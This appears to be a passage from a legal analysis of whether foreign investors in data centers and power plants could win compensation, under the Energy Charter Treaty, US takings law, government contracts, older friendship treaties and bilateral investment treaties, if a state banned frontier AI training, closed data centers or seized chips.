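A data center that buys power from the grid consumes electricity, and the treaty's definition of energy-sector activity does not include consumption. The omission looks deliberate, because in the treaty text that UNCTAD publishes, the article on the environment defines an "Energy Cycle" that runs from prospecting to consumption. The owner of a large campus with a 15-year power contract could argue that its site is "associated with" the sale of electricity, but the argument would probably fail. A tribunal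 that accepted it would have trouble explaining why an aluminum smelter or a supermarket chain was not an energy investment too.

Some campuses also have a small energy business. If the owner pipes waste heat to nearby homes, the treaty's wording on heat seems to cover the pipes and the supply contracts. Batteries that store electricity for sale back to the grid might also qualify. These assets are usually worth very little compared with the chips, so a claim limited to them would cover little of the owner's loss from a training ban.

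If a data center has its own power plant, the plant qualifies for protection under the Energy Charter Treaty. The treaty's definition covers production as well as sale, so it should not matter that all the electricity goes to the data center. It is less clear whether the rest of the campus qualifies. Suppose the plant cost $1 billion and the buildings and chips cost $9 billion. On a narrow reading, the treaty protects only the plant. On a broad reading, the whole campus is a single investment associated with power production, and the owner can claim for all $10 billion.

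The words "associated with" give the broad reading some support because they cover more than the energy activity itself. But the plant serves a campus built for computing. It would be odd for a $9 billion computing business to gain treaty protection because its owner had installed gas turbines when the local grid was full. A tribunal seems more likely to separate the plant from the rest of the campus, and the owner would then have to prove its losses on the plant alone.

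An investor in **a separate company that owns only the plant** has little trouble with jurisdiction, because running a power station is on the agreed list of examples. An investor that relies on control rather than ownership must prove that it actually controls the company, for instance through its equity share or its influence over management and the board.

The plant company has the best access to the treaty but the most indirect injury, because a training ban regulates computing rather than power stations. If the ban let the campus continue with inference, the plant might keep its customer and lose nothing. If the campus had to close, the loss would depend on whether the plant was connected to the grid. A connected plant could sell its electricity elsewhere, perhaps at a lower price, while an isolated one might become worthless. The state would also argue that the company's real complaint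 was against a customer that had stopped paying.

### Exits and the sunset clause

A country leaves the ECT one year after it gives notice, or on a later date if the notice specifies one. The Dutch database gives exact exit dates for France, Germany and the Netherlands. Britain and the EU left in 2025, and a membership map from the Energy Charter (2025) shows both as observers by June 30, 2025.

| Party | Exit took effect | Protection of older investments ends |
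|---|---|---|
| France | December 8, 2023 | December 2043 |
| Germany | December 20, 2023 | December 2043 |
| United Kingdom | April 2025 | April 2045 |
| Netherlands | June 28, 2025 | June 2045 |
| European Union | June 2025 | June 2045 |

The last column follows from the treaty's sunset clause, Article 47(3), under which the treaty continues to apply for 20 years to investments that existed when the exit took effect.

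Suppose a Japanese utility finished a gas-fired plant beside a German data center in 2021, and Germany bans frontier training and closes the data center in 2030. The utility could bring an ECT claim because it already held the plant when Germany left the treaty in December 2023. It could not bring one for a second, identical plant finished on the same site in 2026, even though both plants lost the same customer to the ban.

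The result is the same if the utility buys an existing plant. The treaty's definition of making an investment includes acquiring all or part of an existing one, so a Japanese company that bought a 2015 power station in 2026 made its investment in 2026. The text does not settle whether expanding a plant counts as a new investment. If the utility had added turbines to its 2021 plant in 2025, it would argue that it had only improved a protected investment, and Germany would argue that the turbines were a new investment.

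The ECT's sunset clause protects investors much more than the USMCA transition clause under which TC Energy's Keystone XL claim failed, because it keeps all "the provisions of this Treaty" in force after a state withdraws, including the promises to investors. Germany could therefore breach the ECT in 2030, more than six years after leaving it.

The clause also protects investors based in the departing country. A German company that owned a power plant in Japan when Germany left the treaty in December 2023 can still bring a treaty claim against Japan. Where both states have left, the treaty covers only investments made before the earlier exit. A German company's investment in a British power plant must therefore date from before December 2023, even though Britain stayed until 2025.

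The EU was itself a party to the treaty, so if it banned training through an EU regulation, an investor with an older plant might name the EU as the respondent, alone or alongside the host state. Only states can join ICSID, so a claim against the EU would have to use other rules, such as UNCITRAL's.

The treaty's 20-year sunset clause helps data center investors less than its length suggests, because much of the spending on large AI campuses in Europe came after France and Germany had left the treaty. The clause mostly protects older power stations and grid investments, some of which now supply data centers.

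### The modernized treaty

Members began revising the ECT in 2018 and planned to adopt a new text in November 2022. EU states could not agree whether to support it, so members did not adopt it until December 3, 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT and the Provisional Application*.

Most of the new text is not fully in force. Full entry into force requires ratification by three-quarters of the members, and the text will then bind only those that have ratified it. A majority of the remaining members have applied it provisionally since September 3, 2025. Eleven declined, including Japan and Switzerland, counting those listed by the law firm Steptoe (2025) and Romania, which gave notice late. Some of them had negotiated the reform for years and voted for it, according to IISD's *Several States Not Provisionally applying ECT Reform* (2025).

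The countries that had already left are unaffected. During their sunset periods, they remain bound by the old text. A Japanese claim against Germany, France, Britain or the Netherlands would therefore use the 1994 wording, and that helps the investor, because the revision narrows nearly every promise it might rely on:

- The old text promises "stable, equitable, favourable and transparent conditions", words that investors have often used to challenge unexpected changes in the law. The new text drops them and lists the kinds of conduct that count as unfair.
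- Under the new text, a non-discriminatory measure that protects public health, safety or the environment is not indirect expropriation unless it is "manifestly excessive". The old text has no such clause.
- The new text requires a tribunal to decline a case if the dispute was foreseeable when the investor acquired the asset. Under the old one, the state has to persuade the tribunal that the investor abused the process, as Australia did against Philip Morris.

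A government defending a training ban would much prefer the new version of the Energy Charter Treaty, but countries that left the treaty to escape its obligations are bound by the old version into the 2040s.

Two revisions to the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) entered fully into force on September 3, 2025. One ends protection in every member state for investments in a few fuels, such as fuel wood and wood charcoal. Under the other, investments made on or after that date in coal, oil, gas and some related products have no protection in the EU states that still belong to the treaty. Ireland is one of those states and hosts many data centers. A Japanese company that built a gas plant for an Irish data center campus in 2026 would have no ECT protection for it. Gas plants that already existed in those EU states will lose protection later, in most cases in September 2035, under a separate revision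 that members are so far applying only provisionally.

### The intra-EU objection

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has ruled in two judgments that investors from one EU state may not arbitrate against another under an investment treaty. States raise this as the intra-EU objection.

In *Achmea* (2018), a Dutch insurer had won an award against Slovakia under a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia. The EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law. Arbitrators might have to interpret EU law, but they are outside the EU's judicial system and cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice as national courts can.

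*Komstroy* (2021) extended this to the ECT. The Court of Justice stated that the treaty's arbitration clause, Article 26, does not apply between an EU state and an investor from another EU state. The dispute itself involved no EU member, since a Ukrainian company was suing Moldova. It reached the court only because the arbitration had its legal seat in Paris and the French courts asked for guidance.

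These judgments bind EU governments and courts, but most arbitrators have not considered themselves bound, because a tribunal takes its powers from the treaty and Article 26 contains no exception for EU members. According to Steptoe, most ECT tribunals in such disputes have accepted jurisdiction. Gantz identifies one that declined it, in Green Power v. Spain, where the tribunal had its seat in the EU and gave EU law priority.

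On February 18, 2026, the EU and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement on how to interpret the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* lists it as in force for Germany and Sweden since June 25, 2026, and a later entry there adds France from July 11 and Bulgaria from September 3. Under the agreement's text, as reproduced by the energy law journal OGEL, Article 26 of the ECT is no basis for arbitration within the EU, and the ECT's sunset clause has no legal effect there.

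It is too early to know whether tribunals will accept this. In July 2026, ICSID published an award on a €353 million claim by Irish and German wind investors against Germany. Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026) reports that a majority of the arbitrators found that they had jurisdiction, but all three rejected the claim on its merits. An EU investor that wins may still struggle to collect inside the EU, where courts have set aside awards of this kind. German courts had already ruled against RWE and Uniper's attempts to arbitrate over the Dutch coal ban.

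None of this applies to a Japanese investor. The court's reasoning concerns obligations between EU members, and Japan is not a member. Japan did not sign the 2026 agreement, and under general treaty law other states cannot give up its investors' rights. The agreement's operative words also cover only relations within the EU.

Eurus Energy, a Tokyo company, won an ECT award against Spain over its renewable energy investments there. Because Eurus is not an EU investor, the case had no intra-EU problem, but Spain still resisted paying for years. In September 2026, a federal judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay more than €106 million to Blasket Renewable Investments, rather than to Eurus itself, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*.

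The choice of claimant could decide such a case. Many Japanese companies invest in Europe through a Dutch or Luxembourg subsidiary. If the Dutch subsidiary sued Germany over a power plant, Germany would raise the intra-EU objection. That objection should not apply if the Japanese parent sued instead, relying on its indirect ownership of the plant.

### AET v. Germany

The most useful pending case for judging an ECT claim over a training ban concerns coal power. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), a publicly owned utility from the Swiss canton of Ticino, holds shares in a large coal-fired power station at Lünen in western Germany. In 2020 Germany decided to ban coal-fired electricity generation, and AET is seeking compensation for the effect on its shares.

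ICSID registered AET's case on October 20, 2023, two months before Germany's exit from the ECT took effect. Nacimiento, Gayer and colleagues (2025) note in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* that Klesch, a British investor in a German oil refinery, brought a claim at about the same time. As they explain, the sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after Germany's exit, so both investors could have filed later.

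AET's case resembles a Japanese claim over a German training ban. Switzerland, like Japan, is outside the EU, so the intra-EU objection does not apply, and the 1994 text governs both claims. In both, the measure is a general law that ends an activity nationwide for a public purpose and applies to German and foreign owners alike. Germany settled the Swedish company Vattenfall's ECT claim over the nuclear phase-out, so no tribunal has yet ruled on whether a German phase-out of an energy source breached the treaty. The claims differ in how easily the asset meets the treaty's definition of an investment. A coal plant is plainly part of the energy sector, so an award for AET would not help a data center owner prove that its campus is too.

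In its main pleading, Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET) (2024) claims compensation for the ban and for extra tax losses, with interest at four percentage points above the euro interbank rate. It denies any duty to reduce its own losses. In its latest pleading, which Transnational Dispute Management's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026) summarizes, Germany challenges the investment itself, arguing that AET did not examine German law before investing and that Swiss law already obliged it to leave the plant. Germany also points to disappointing offers for the plant in 2018, two years before the ban.

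Alliance Sud, a Swiss advocacy group that campaigns against this kind of arbitration, makes the related criticism that the plant has lost money every year since it was built. The group is partisan, but AET's financial accounts should make the claim easy to check. If an AI campus was losing money before a training ban, the state could use similar evidence to argue that the ban had destroyed little of value.

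Germany filed that pleading on May 18, 2026. Germany also contests the tribunal's jurisdiction, and under the usual ICSID sequence AET would answer that objection before a hearing. The Investor-State Law Guide's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v. Federal Republic of Germany* still listed the case as pending on June 29, 2026.

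## What can an investor without a treaty claim do?

An investor that cannot take the United States to arbitration can sue for a taking of property under the US Constitution, sue on a contract with the government, or ask its home state to bring a claim. Almost any owner of an American data center can bring a takings suit, but it would probably succeed only if the government took over the chips or the site. A contract claim requires a kind of promise from the government that few investors are likely to have. A claim by the home state is slow, and the investor does not control it. No American court has ruled on a training ban, so the conclusions below about such a ban are inferences from other cases.

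### Suing in the Court of Federal Claims

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this protection to foreign owners in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931). In 1917 the United States requisitioned contracts for two ships that a New York yard was building for a Russian company. The government set compensation at about $1.4 million, but the company said the contracts were worth $4 million. The Court held that an owner from a friendly country is entitled to the full value of its property at the time of the taking, regardless of how its own government treats American property.

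Under the Tucker Act, large claims of this kind go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides without a jury. The owner has six years to file. The court can award money but generally cannot block a law. It also cannot hear a claim if the owner already has another suit pending against the government over the same facts, so an owner that first asked a different court to strike down the ban might have to wait.

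The U.S. Code's *Aliens' privilege to sue* sets an extra condition for foreign claimants, who can sue in the court only if their country lets Americans sue its government in its own courts. Judges apply this reciprocity rule generously. In *Ferreiro v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit revived a suit by Cuban nationals seeking American pensions. The trial court had dismissed it after the State Department reported political interference in Cuban courts, but the appeals court found that the report did not show those courts treated Americans any worse than Cubans. An Emirati fund would therefore have to show that Americans can sue the Emirati government on the same terms as Emiratis.

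The fund could often avoid the question if the company it invested in sued instead. In the Texas example, the Delaware company is American and can sue in its own name, and its foreign shareholders would benefit through their shares. But the shareholders must be able to make the company sue, and MGX might need its partners' agreement because it is only one of Aligned's owners.

### When does regulation become a taking?

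American courts treat a physical seizure differently from a restriction on use. In *Horne*, raisin growers challenged a federal program that required them to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as when it takes land, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under this "per se" rule, the owner does not have to show that the loss was severe or the program unreasonable.

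Owners who keep their property but lose some use of it have to rely on one of two harder tests:

- Under *Lucas* (1992), a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. The owner in that case had bought two beachfront lots before South Carolina barred him from building on them.
- Under *Penn Central* (1978), the court weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. New York had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could continue to run the station profitably.

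The *Lucas* test helps owners of chips less than owners of land. The majority in that case wrote that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A data center owner could reply that it uses its chips rather than selling them. But in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, even though selling them was the most profitable use, because the owners could still keep and display them.

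The closest precedent for a training ban is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping to free equipment and miners for copper and other scarce metals. Small mines were exempt, and the others could only maintain their equipment and keep their tunnels safe. The order lasted until June 1945. Six mining companies sued, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if they won.

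The Court held that the order was not a taking. The government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment, and it did not want the gold. The Court accepted that a regulation can reduce the value of property so much that it becomes a taking, but held that losing the most profitable use is not necessarily enough. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the closure had the same practical effect as a temporary seizure.

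A government defending a training ban would rely heavily on this decision. The owner would answer that the Court emphasized the war and the temporary nature of the restrictions, whereas a training ban might be permanent and come in peacetime. Those are real differences, but the miners had a stronger case than many data center owners would in one respect, because a closed gold mine earns nothing from gold, while a data center barred from training models can still earn money from inference.

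### The three versions of the ban

Under version A, which permits inference, a takings claim would probably fail. The site and chips still have a valuable use, so *Lucas* does not apply, and under *Penn Central* even a large fall in value may not be enough. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law that had allegedly cut the value of some land by 75%, and in 1915 it upheld a ban on brickmaking that had allegedly cost one owner more than 90%. The best claimant would be the owner of a remote training cluster that had lost its only customer and could not find another.

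An investor could also challenge inspections as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. The Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections tied to a permit or license. Inspections of a licensed data center would probably fall within that exception. Permanent government equipment inside the building would be easier to challenge.

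If the site had to close, as in version B, the owner would lose more but would still have land, a building and perhaps a valuable grid connection. It could sell the site for another use and sell the chips to someone allowed to run them, so the *Lucas* test would be hard to meet. A *Penn Central* claim would be stronger than in version A, but still doubtful because of *Central Eureka*. The owner would have a stronger case if the government also barred it from selling or exporting the chips, because they might then have no lawful use.

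The owner should expect to be paid only in Version C. If the United States took the chips, *Horne* would require compensation. A temporary takeover would also require payment, probably based on the cost of renting the equipment.

The dispute would then be over how much the government owes. Suppose a company's chips were worth $4 billion before a training ban and $2.5 billion afterward, and the government took them a month later. The government would offer $2.5 billion. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the project for which the government takes the property, so the owner would argue that the ban and the takeover were parts of one project. If that argument succeeded, the owner would recover close to $4 billion, but not normally the profits it had expected to make with the chips.

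### When does a government promise survive a change of law?

A contract can protect an investor more than the Constitution does. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators lacked the money to close all the failing savings banks, known as thrifts, so they encouraged investors to take them over. In return, they agreed to let the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their legally required capital. Congress prohibited this in 1989. Regulators seized two of the three thrifts that sued, and the third survived only by raising private capital.

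Seven of the nine justices held the government liable, but they disagreed about why. The government had argued that a contract limits Congress's power to change the law only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Four justices thought this rule did not apply, because the contracts left Congress free to change the law and only made the government pay if it did. Three others applied the rule and found the promises clear enough to meet it.

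The government also argued that it should not have to pay for a "public and general" act of Congress. Some justices answered that the 1989 law was meant partly to free the government from its own bad bargains. A training ban would have a different purpose, so this defense would be stronger than it was in *Winstar*. An investor would need to rely on the other answer in the case, that the defense fails if the contract puts the risk of legal change on the government.

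If a company leases federal land for a data center, a lease that allows it to train AI models does not guarantee that training will stay legal, and a clause requiring the company to obey all applicable laws would weaken its case further. A clause in which the government agreed to cover losses from later limits on training would support a claim for damages, but the agency would need legal authority to agree to it. Agencies usually cannot accept open-ended liabilities without approval from Congress. Contracts to sell computing services to the government are a weaker basis for a claim, because most federal purchasing contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience and limit what it then owes.

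Even when the government has made a clear promise, the damages for breaking it are uncertain. Glendale Federal, one of the *Winstar* thrifts, won about $909 million at trial in 1999, but the award fell to about $381 million after an appeal.

### The Japanese and Gulf investment deals

The September 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding* between Japan and the United States sets out how Japan would invest $550 billion in American industries, including AI. An investor could not use it to claim compensation for a training ban because, under paragraph 21, it creates no legally binding rights or obligations and gives no rights to third parties. A separate US–Japan technology memorandum, signed in October 2025, covers AI but is also not binding, and The Dallas Express reports that it can end on 180 days' notice.

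Contracts for individual projects could be binding. Under the $550 billion memorandum, the United States intends to arrange leases of federal land, supplies of water and power, and buyers for what the projects produce. One of those contracts could contain a *Winstar* promise. But the memorandum also puts the United States or its designees in charge of the special company that holds each investment. If a training ban breached a contract held by that company, Japan might have to persuade the company's American manager to sue the United States. A Japanese lender would be better protected by its own contract with the U.S. government.

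The Gulf agreements do not seem to offer investors more. The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership in May 2025. The White House described its November 2025 AI agreement with Saudi Arabia as a memorandum of understanding, which governments often use when they do not intend to be legally bound. The public descriptions of both deals cover investment, technology and security, but not any right to compensation after a change of law. A Gulf fund would need a specific project contract, or an unpublished term in one of the deals, to have such a right.

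### Asking the home state to sue

A government can bring an international claim for harm to one of its nationals, a practice called diplomatic protection. The government needs a court with jurisdiction, and the United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Some older treaties give the ICJ jurisdiction instead. Japan's treaty with the United States is the 1953 *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation*, which the United Nations Treaty Series reproduces in full.

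Article VI prohibits either country from taking property of the other's nationals or companies without promptly paying its full equivalent. A protocol extends this to property they own indirectly, so SoftBank's stake in a Texas campus could qualify even if a Delaware company held it. Article V also bars "unreasonable or discriminatory measures" that impair these investors' rights in their businesses or capital. If diplomacy fails, either government can take a dispute about the treaty to the ICJ under Article XXIV.

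Japan could therefore argue that a training ban was unreasonable even if it was not a taking. But the treaty has an exception for essential security interests. The United States can also deny most of the treaty's benefits to a company controlled from a third country, so an Emirati fund could not gain much by investing through a Japanese company.

Germany and the Netherlands have similar friendship treaties from the 1950s, so the Dutch government could in principle bring a claim for Nebius. The UAE has no such treaty, so MGX would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy.

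The International Court of Justice applied one of these treaties to an investment in *Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI)* (1989). Two American companies, Raytheon and its subsidiary Machlett, owned an electronics factory in Palermo through an Italian company, ELSI. The factory had almost 900 workers and was losing money, and in March 1968 the owners decided to close it and sell the assets. On April 1 the mayor requisitioned the factory for six months. ELSI filed for bankruptcy later that month, and the United States eventually sued Italy for the owners' losses.

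A panel of five ICJ judges rejected the claim by four votes to one. The owners had not shown that they could have carried out an orderly sale without the requisition, because ELSI was already close to bankruptcy. The panel also held that an act can be unlawful without being arbitrary, so it was not enough that an Italian official had annulled the requisition and an Italian court had called it unlawful. Arbitrary conduct meant a willful disregard of due process that "shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety."

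Judge Schwebel dissented, arguing that Raytheon had ample money to keep ELSI going during a sale. This factual disagreement matters for data centers because many developers carry heavy debts. If a developer was already missing loan payments when a training ban took effect, the United States could argue that the ban had not caused its collapse. Evidence that a rich parent company was ready to support the developer would help, but similar evidence did not persuade the majority in *ELSI*.

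The standard for arbitrary conduct would also make it hard to challenge a ban that Congress had debated and passed on safety grounds. Japan has slightly better wording to work with because its treaty prohibits "unreasonable" measures, while the agreement in *ELSI* prohibited "arbitrary" ones. It is unclear whether the ICJ would treat the two words differently.

This route can also be slow. The judgment in *ELSI* came in July 1989, 21 years after the requisition. The investor must normally exhaust its remedies in the host state's courts first, and the panel held that this requirement still applies when a friendship treaty doesn't mention it. SoftBank or its American company would probably have to finish a takings suit before Japan could go to the ICJ.

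The home state can also decline to sue, or settle for less than the investor wants. Japan would have to weigh a suit against its wider relationship with Washington. The executive order issued with the 2025 investment deal allows the United States to change the agreed terms if Japan does not keep its commitments. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* interprets this as a threat of higher tariffs. Washington can also end the 1953 treaty, which has no sunset clause, on one year's notice.

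### Insurance and the choice between routes

An investor can also buy political-risk insurance, which pays for specified losses caused by governments. Japan's state insurer, NEXI, for example, insures Japanese companies and banks abroad. Policies commonly cover expropriation but exclude good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation, so a typical policy would be much more likely to pay if the government seized chips than if it banned training. The investor must buy the policy before the loss becomes likely, and an insurer that pays usually takes over the investor's claim against the government.

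| Route | Who controls the claim | What the claimant must prove | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings suit | The owner, often an American company | A physical taking, or regulation severe enough under *Lucas* or *Penn Central* | Market value of what the government took, with interest |
| Contract suit | The party to the contract | A binding promise that puts the cost of legal change on the government | Damages for breach, sometimes including lost profits |
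| ICJ claim | The home state | A treaty breach that caused the loss, normally after domestic remedies have failed | Reparation paid to the home state, which decides whether to pass it on |
| Insurance | The policyholder | A loss that the policy covers | Payment up to the policy limit |

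## Would a training ban breach an investment treaty?

A training ban that still allowed inference (version A) would probably not breach most investment treaties, unless the state had promised a particular investor that training would stay legal or had exempted that investor's domestic competitors. An order to close data centers (version B) would be easier to challenge, and the result would depend heavily on the treaty's wording. A government that took the chips without paying for them (version C) would almost certainly be in breach unless it had a security defense. These are inferences from disputes over tobacco, chemicals, mines and energy.

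Investors would rely mainly on the state's treaty promises not to expropriate without compensation, to treat investments fairly and equitably, and not to discriminate against foreign owners. They usually allege breaches of all three in the same claim.

### How much does the owner have to lose?

Expropriation is direct when the state takes title or possession, and indirect when the owner keeps title but loses substantially all of the investment's value or use. Versions A and B could only be indirect expropriation, and the owner would have to show what tribunals call "substantial deprivation".

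Most tribunals set that threshold high. Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variant, so that smokers would not mistake "light" or "blue" packs for safer ones, and required health warnings covering 80% of the pack. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its 13 products and claimed about $22 million. According to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, the tribunal accepted that the business might have been more profitable without the single-variant rule, but found no indirect expropriation because enough value remained.

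Glamis Gold, a Canadian company, lost a claim against the United States in 2009 for a similar reason. It planned an open-pit mine in California, and the state then required miners to refill their pits. Glamis argued that this made the project worthless, but the tribunal calculated that the project was still worth more than $20 million.

Suppose a data center campus was worth $10 billion before a version A ban and $6 billion afterward, because inference customers pay less than the laboratory that had rented it for training. The owner has lost $4 billion but almost certainly has no expropriation claim. If the value instead fell to $500 million because no inference customer wanted such a remote site, the owner would have a serious argument. Treaties do not set a percentage loss that counts as expropriation, so the result for a loss of 80% is hard to predict.

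The answer also depends on what a tribunal counts as the investment. In Philip Morris v. Uruguay, the company wanted each brand assessed separately, but the tribunal considered the whole Uruguayan business. On that approach, the owners of Aligned, which has 51 campuses, could not base a claim on one training site that had lost its tenant, although a fund that owned only that site could.

Under version B, the owner could still sell the property and the chips, so whether it had suffered substantial deprivation would depend largely on the resale market. If only one country closed its data centers, owners could sell their chips abroad, perhaps at a good price, but if many countries did so at once, there would be many sellers and few buyers.

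An owner that only leases out a building might lose before a tribunal reaches any of these questions. American treaties cover measures "relating to" an investor or its investment. In Methanex v. United States, a Canadian producer of methanol, an ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE, sued after California banned the additive. The tribunal held in 2005 that the ban had no legally significant connection to a company that only supplied an ingredient. The United States could argue the same about a landlord whose tenant had stopped training models. That argument would be weaker if the law also regulated the building, for instance by requiring inspections.

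### Does a public purpose remove the duty to pay?

*Methanex* is also the leading case for the police-powers doctrine. California banned MTBE after it contaminated drinking water, and Methanex claimed about $970 million for the ban's effect on its business. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation, adopted for a public purpose and with due process, is not expropriation and requires no compensation unless the government had given the investor a specific commitment not to regulate in that way.

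Other tribunals have reached similar conclusions. In Chemtura v. Canada (2010), an American manufacturer challenged Canada's decision to end the use of lindane, a pesticide, on crops. The tribunal found that the decision was a valid use of police powers and declined to decide whether the regulator's science was correct. It also noted that lindane products accounted for a fairly small part of the company's Canadian sales. IISD reports that the tribunal in the Uruguayan case held that the tobacco rules could not be an expropriation because Uruguay had adopted them in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to their aim.

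A state can defeat an expropriation claim by relying on its police powers and still lose the case on other grounds. In Saluka v. Czech Republic (2006), a Dutch company held shares in a large Czech bank that the regulator put into forced administration. The tribunal ruled that this was legitimate regulation, not expropriation. But it found a breach of fair and equitable treatment because the government had helped other struggling banks and treated this one differently.

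The award most often cited against the doctrine is Santa Elena v. Costa Rica (2000). Costa Rica had taken a large coastal estate in 1978 to extend a national park. The tribunal held that the environmental purpose, however admirable, did not affect the duty to pay, and awarded $16 million including interest. Costa Rica admitted that it had expropriated the land, and the two sides disagreed only about the price. The award therefore strongly supports a claim under version C, but it does not settle whether a regulation that leaves the owner in possession is an expropriation.

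Some tribunals have applied its reasoning to regulation. They argue that treaties require both that an expropriation serve a public purpose and that the state pay for it. If a public purpose were enough to avoid payment, the second requirement would have no effect. Other tribunals take a middle position and ask whether the owner's loss is proportionate to the state's aim. That test would make little difference to version A, but it could decide a claim under version B. A state that closed a site altogether would have to explain why it could not have allowed inference and sent inspectors.

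A state would also need some evidence that frontier training is dangerous. Uruguay could point to decades of research on smoking and to a World Health Organization treaty, whereas the evidence on AI is newer and experts disagree about it. This is probably less of a problem than it seems, because tribunals usually ask whether a measure was reasonable when the government adopted it and do not try to settle the science.

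### What do American treaties add?

Newer American treaties answer part of this question. Annex B of the *2012 U.S. Model Bilateral Investment Treaty* lists three factors for tribunals to consider: a measure's economic impact, its interference with "distinct, reasonable investment-backed expectations" and the character of the government's action. These are the *Penn Central* factors from American takings law. The annex also provides that non-discriminatory regulation "designed and applied to protect legitimate public welfare objectives" is not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances".

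The model treaty does not define those circumstances. The US–Korea trade agreement gives the example of an action that is extremely severe or disproportionate in light of its purpose or effect. Version A seems unlikely to qualify. Version B might qualify if the state closed sites that nobody could use for frontier training, or stopped owners from selling their chips.

The annex dates from the 2000s, and most American bilateral investment treaties are older, so they lack it. A Bahraini fund suing over a Texas campus would therefore have a more favorable treaty than a Singaporean or Korean fund would. The table compares the main treaties that might apply.

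| Treaty | "Rare circumstances" wording on expropriation | Fair-treatment clause |
|---|---|---|
| US BITs with Bahrain, Jordan and eastern European states | No | Broad, with international law as a minimum |
| US trade agreements with Singapore, South Korea and Oman | Yes | Tied to the customary minimum standard |
| CPTPP, which Japanese investors could use against Britain | Yes | Tied to the customary minimum standard |
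| Energy Charter Treaty, 1994 text | No | Broad |

### When the state takes the chips

Version C gives the owner the strongest claim because it is *direct* expropriation. The owner does not need to prove how much value remains in the rest of its business, and the state cannot rely on the "rare circumstances" clause, which covers only indirect expropriation. Even if the state has a good reason for the takeover, it is lawful only if the state pays compensation.

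The U.S. government's model treaty requires prompt compensation equal to the property's fair market value as it stood immediately before the expropriation. The valuation must ignore any change in value caused by people already knowing the expropriation was coming. In the earlier example, where the chips' value fell from $4 billion to $2.5 billion after a training ban, this rule would support the owner's argument that the ban and the takeover were one project. Documents showing when officials began planning the takeover could therefore raise the compensation by $1.5 billion.

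If an owner secretly ran training above the threshold and a court ordered it to forfeit the chips as a penalty, police powers would normally cover the forfeiture. But a state could not avoid compensating law-abiding owners just by declaring their chips illegal to possess and then collecting them for its own use.

### Two standards of fairness

An investor that has not lost enough to prove expropriation can still claim that the state treated it unfairly. Lightfoot and colleagues expect the fair and equitable treatment standard to be central in technology disputes, and note that its scope depends on the treaty's wording.

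Under a broad clause, many tribunals ask whether the state acted consistently, transparently and proportionately, and whether it respected the investor's legitimate expectations. The customary minimum standard is narrower. It began as protection against outrageous conduct, and the *Glamis* tribunal still required something close to that, such as manifest arbitrariness, blatant unfairness or a complete lack of due process. Other tribunals have been less strict. Critics of investment arbitration asked the United States to add the *Glamis* test to its model treaty when it revised the treaty. The United States refused, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New 2012 U.S. Model BIT*, so investors can still argue for a broader reading.

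A dispute in South Korea shows the kind of evidence investors look for under the minimum standard. Coupang is an American-listed online retailer that makes more than 90% of its sales in Korea. In November 2025 it disclosed a data breach affecting about 33 million customer accounts, and several Korean agencies opened investigations. Greenoaks and Altimeter, two American investment firms with Coupang shares worth more than $1.5 billion, responded in January with a *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026). They allege that the government used the breach as a pretext to help Korean and Chinese competitors, and that at least 14 agencies became involved, some with no responsibility for data protection.

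Much of the notice compares Coupang with other companies. Greenoaks and Altimeter point out that SK Telecom, a Korean carrier, was fined only $91 million after a cyberattack on the SIM data of at least 23 million customers. They also quote politicians who called for Coupang to go out of business. Korea rejects the investors' account. ABC News' *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang* (2026) reports that Seoul also disputed similar allegations from Congress.

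As far as the public record shows, the dispute had not become an arbitration by early November. Three more shareholders gave notice in February, making five, and a formal claim can follow after 90 days, according to Financial News' *Three More Coupang Shareholders File ISDS Notices of Intent* (2026). In March the first two firms dropped a request for an American trade investigation but kept their treaty claim, MLex's *Coupang's US investors drop USTR petition, still pursue arbitration under FTA* (2026) reports. The waiting period on their notice ended in April. On November 5 a Seoul court rejected Coupang's own suit against a fine of 423 billion won (about $315 million), according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026).

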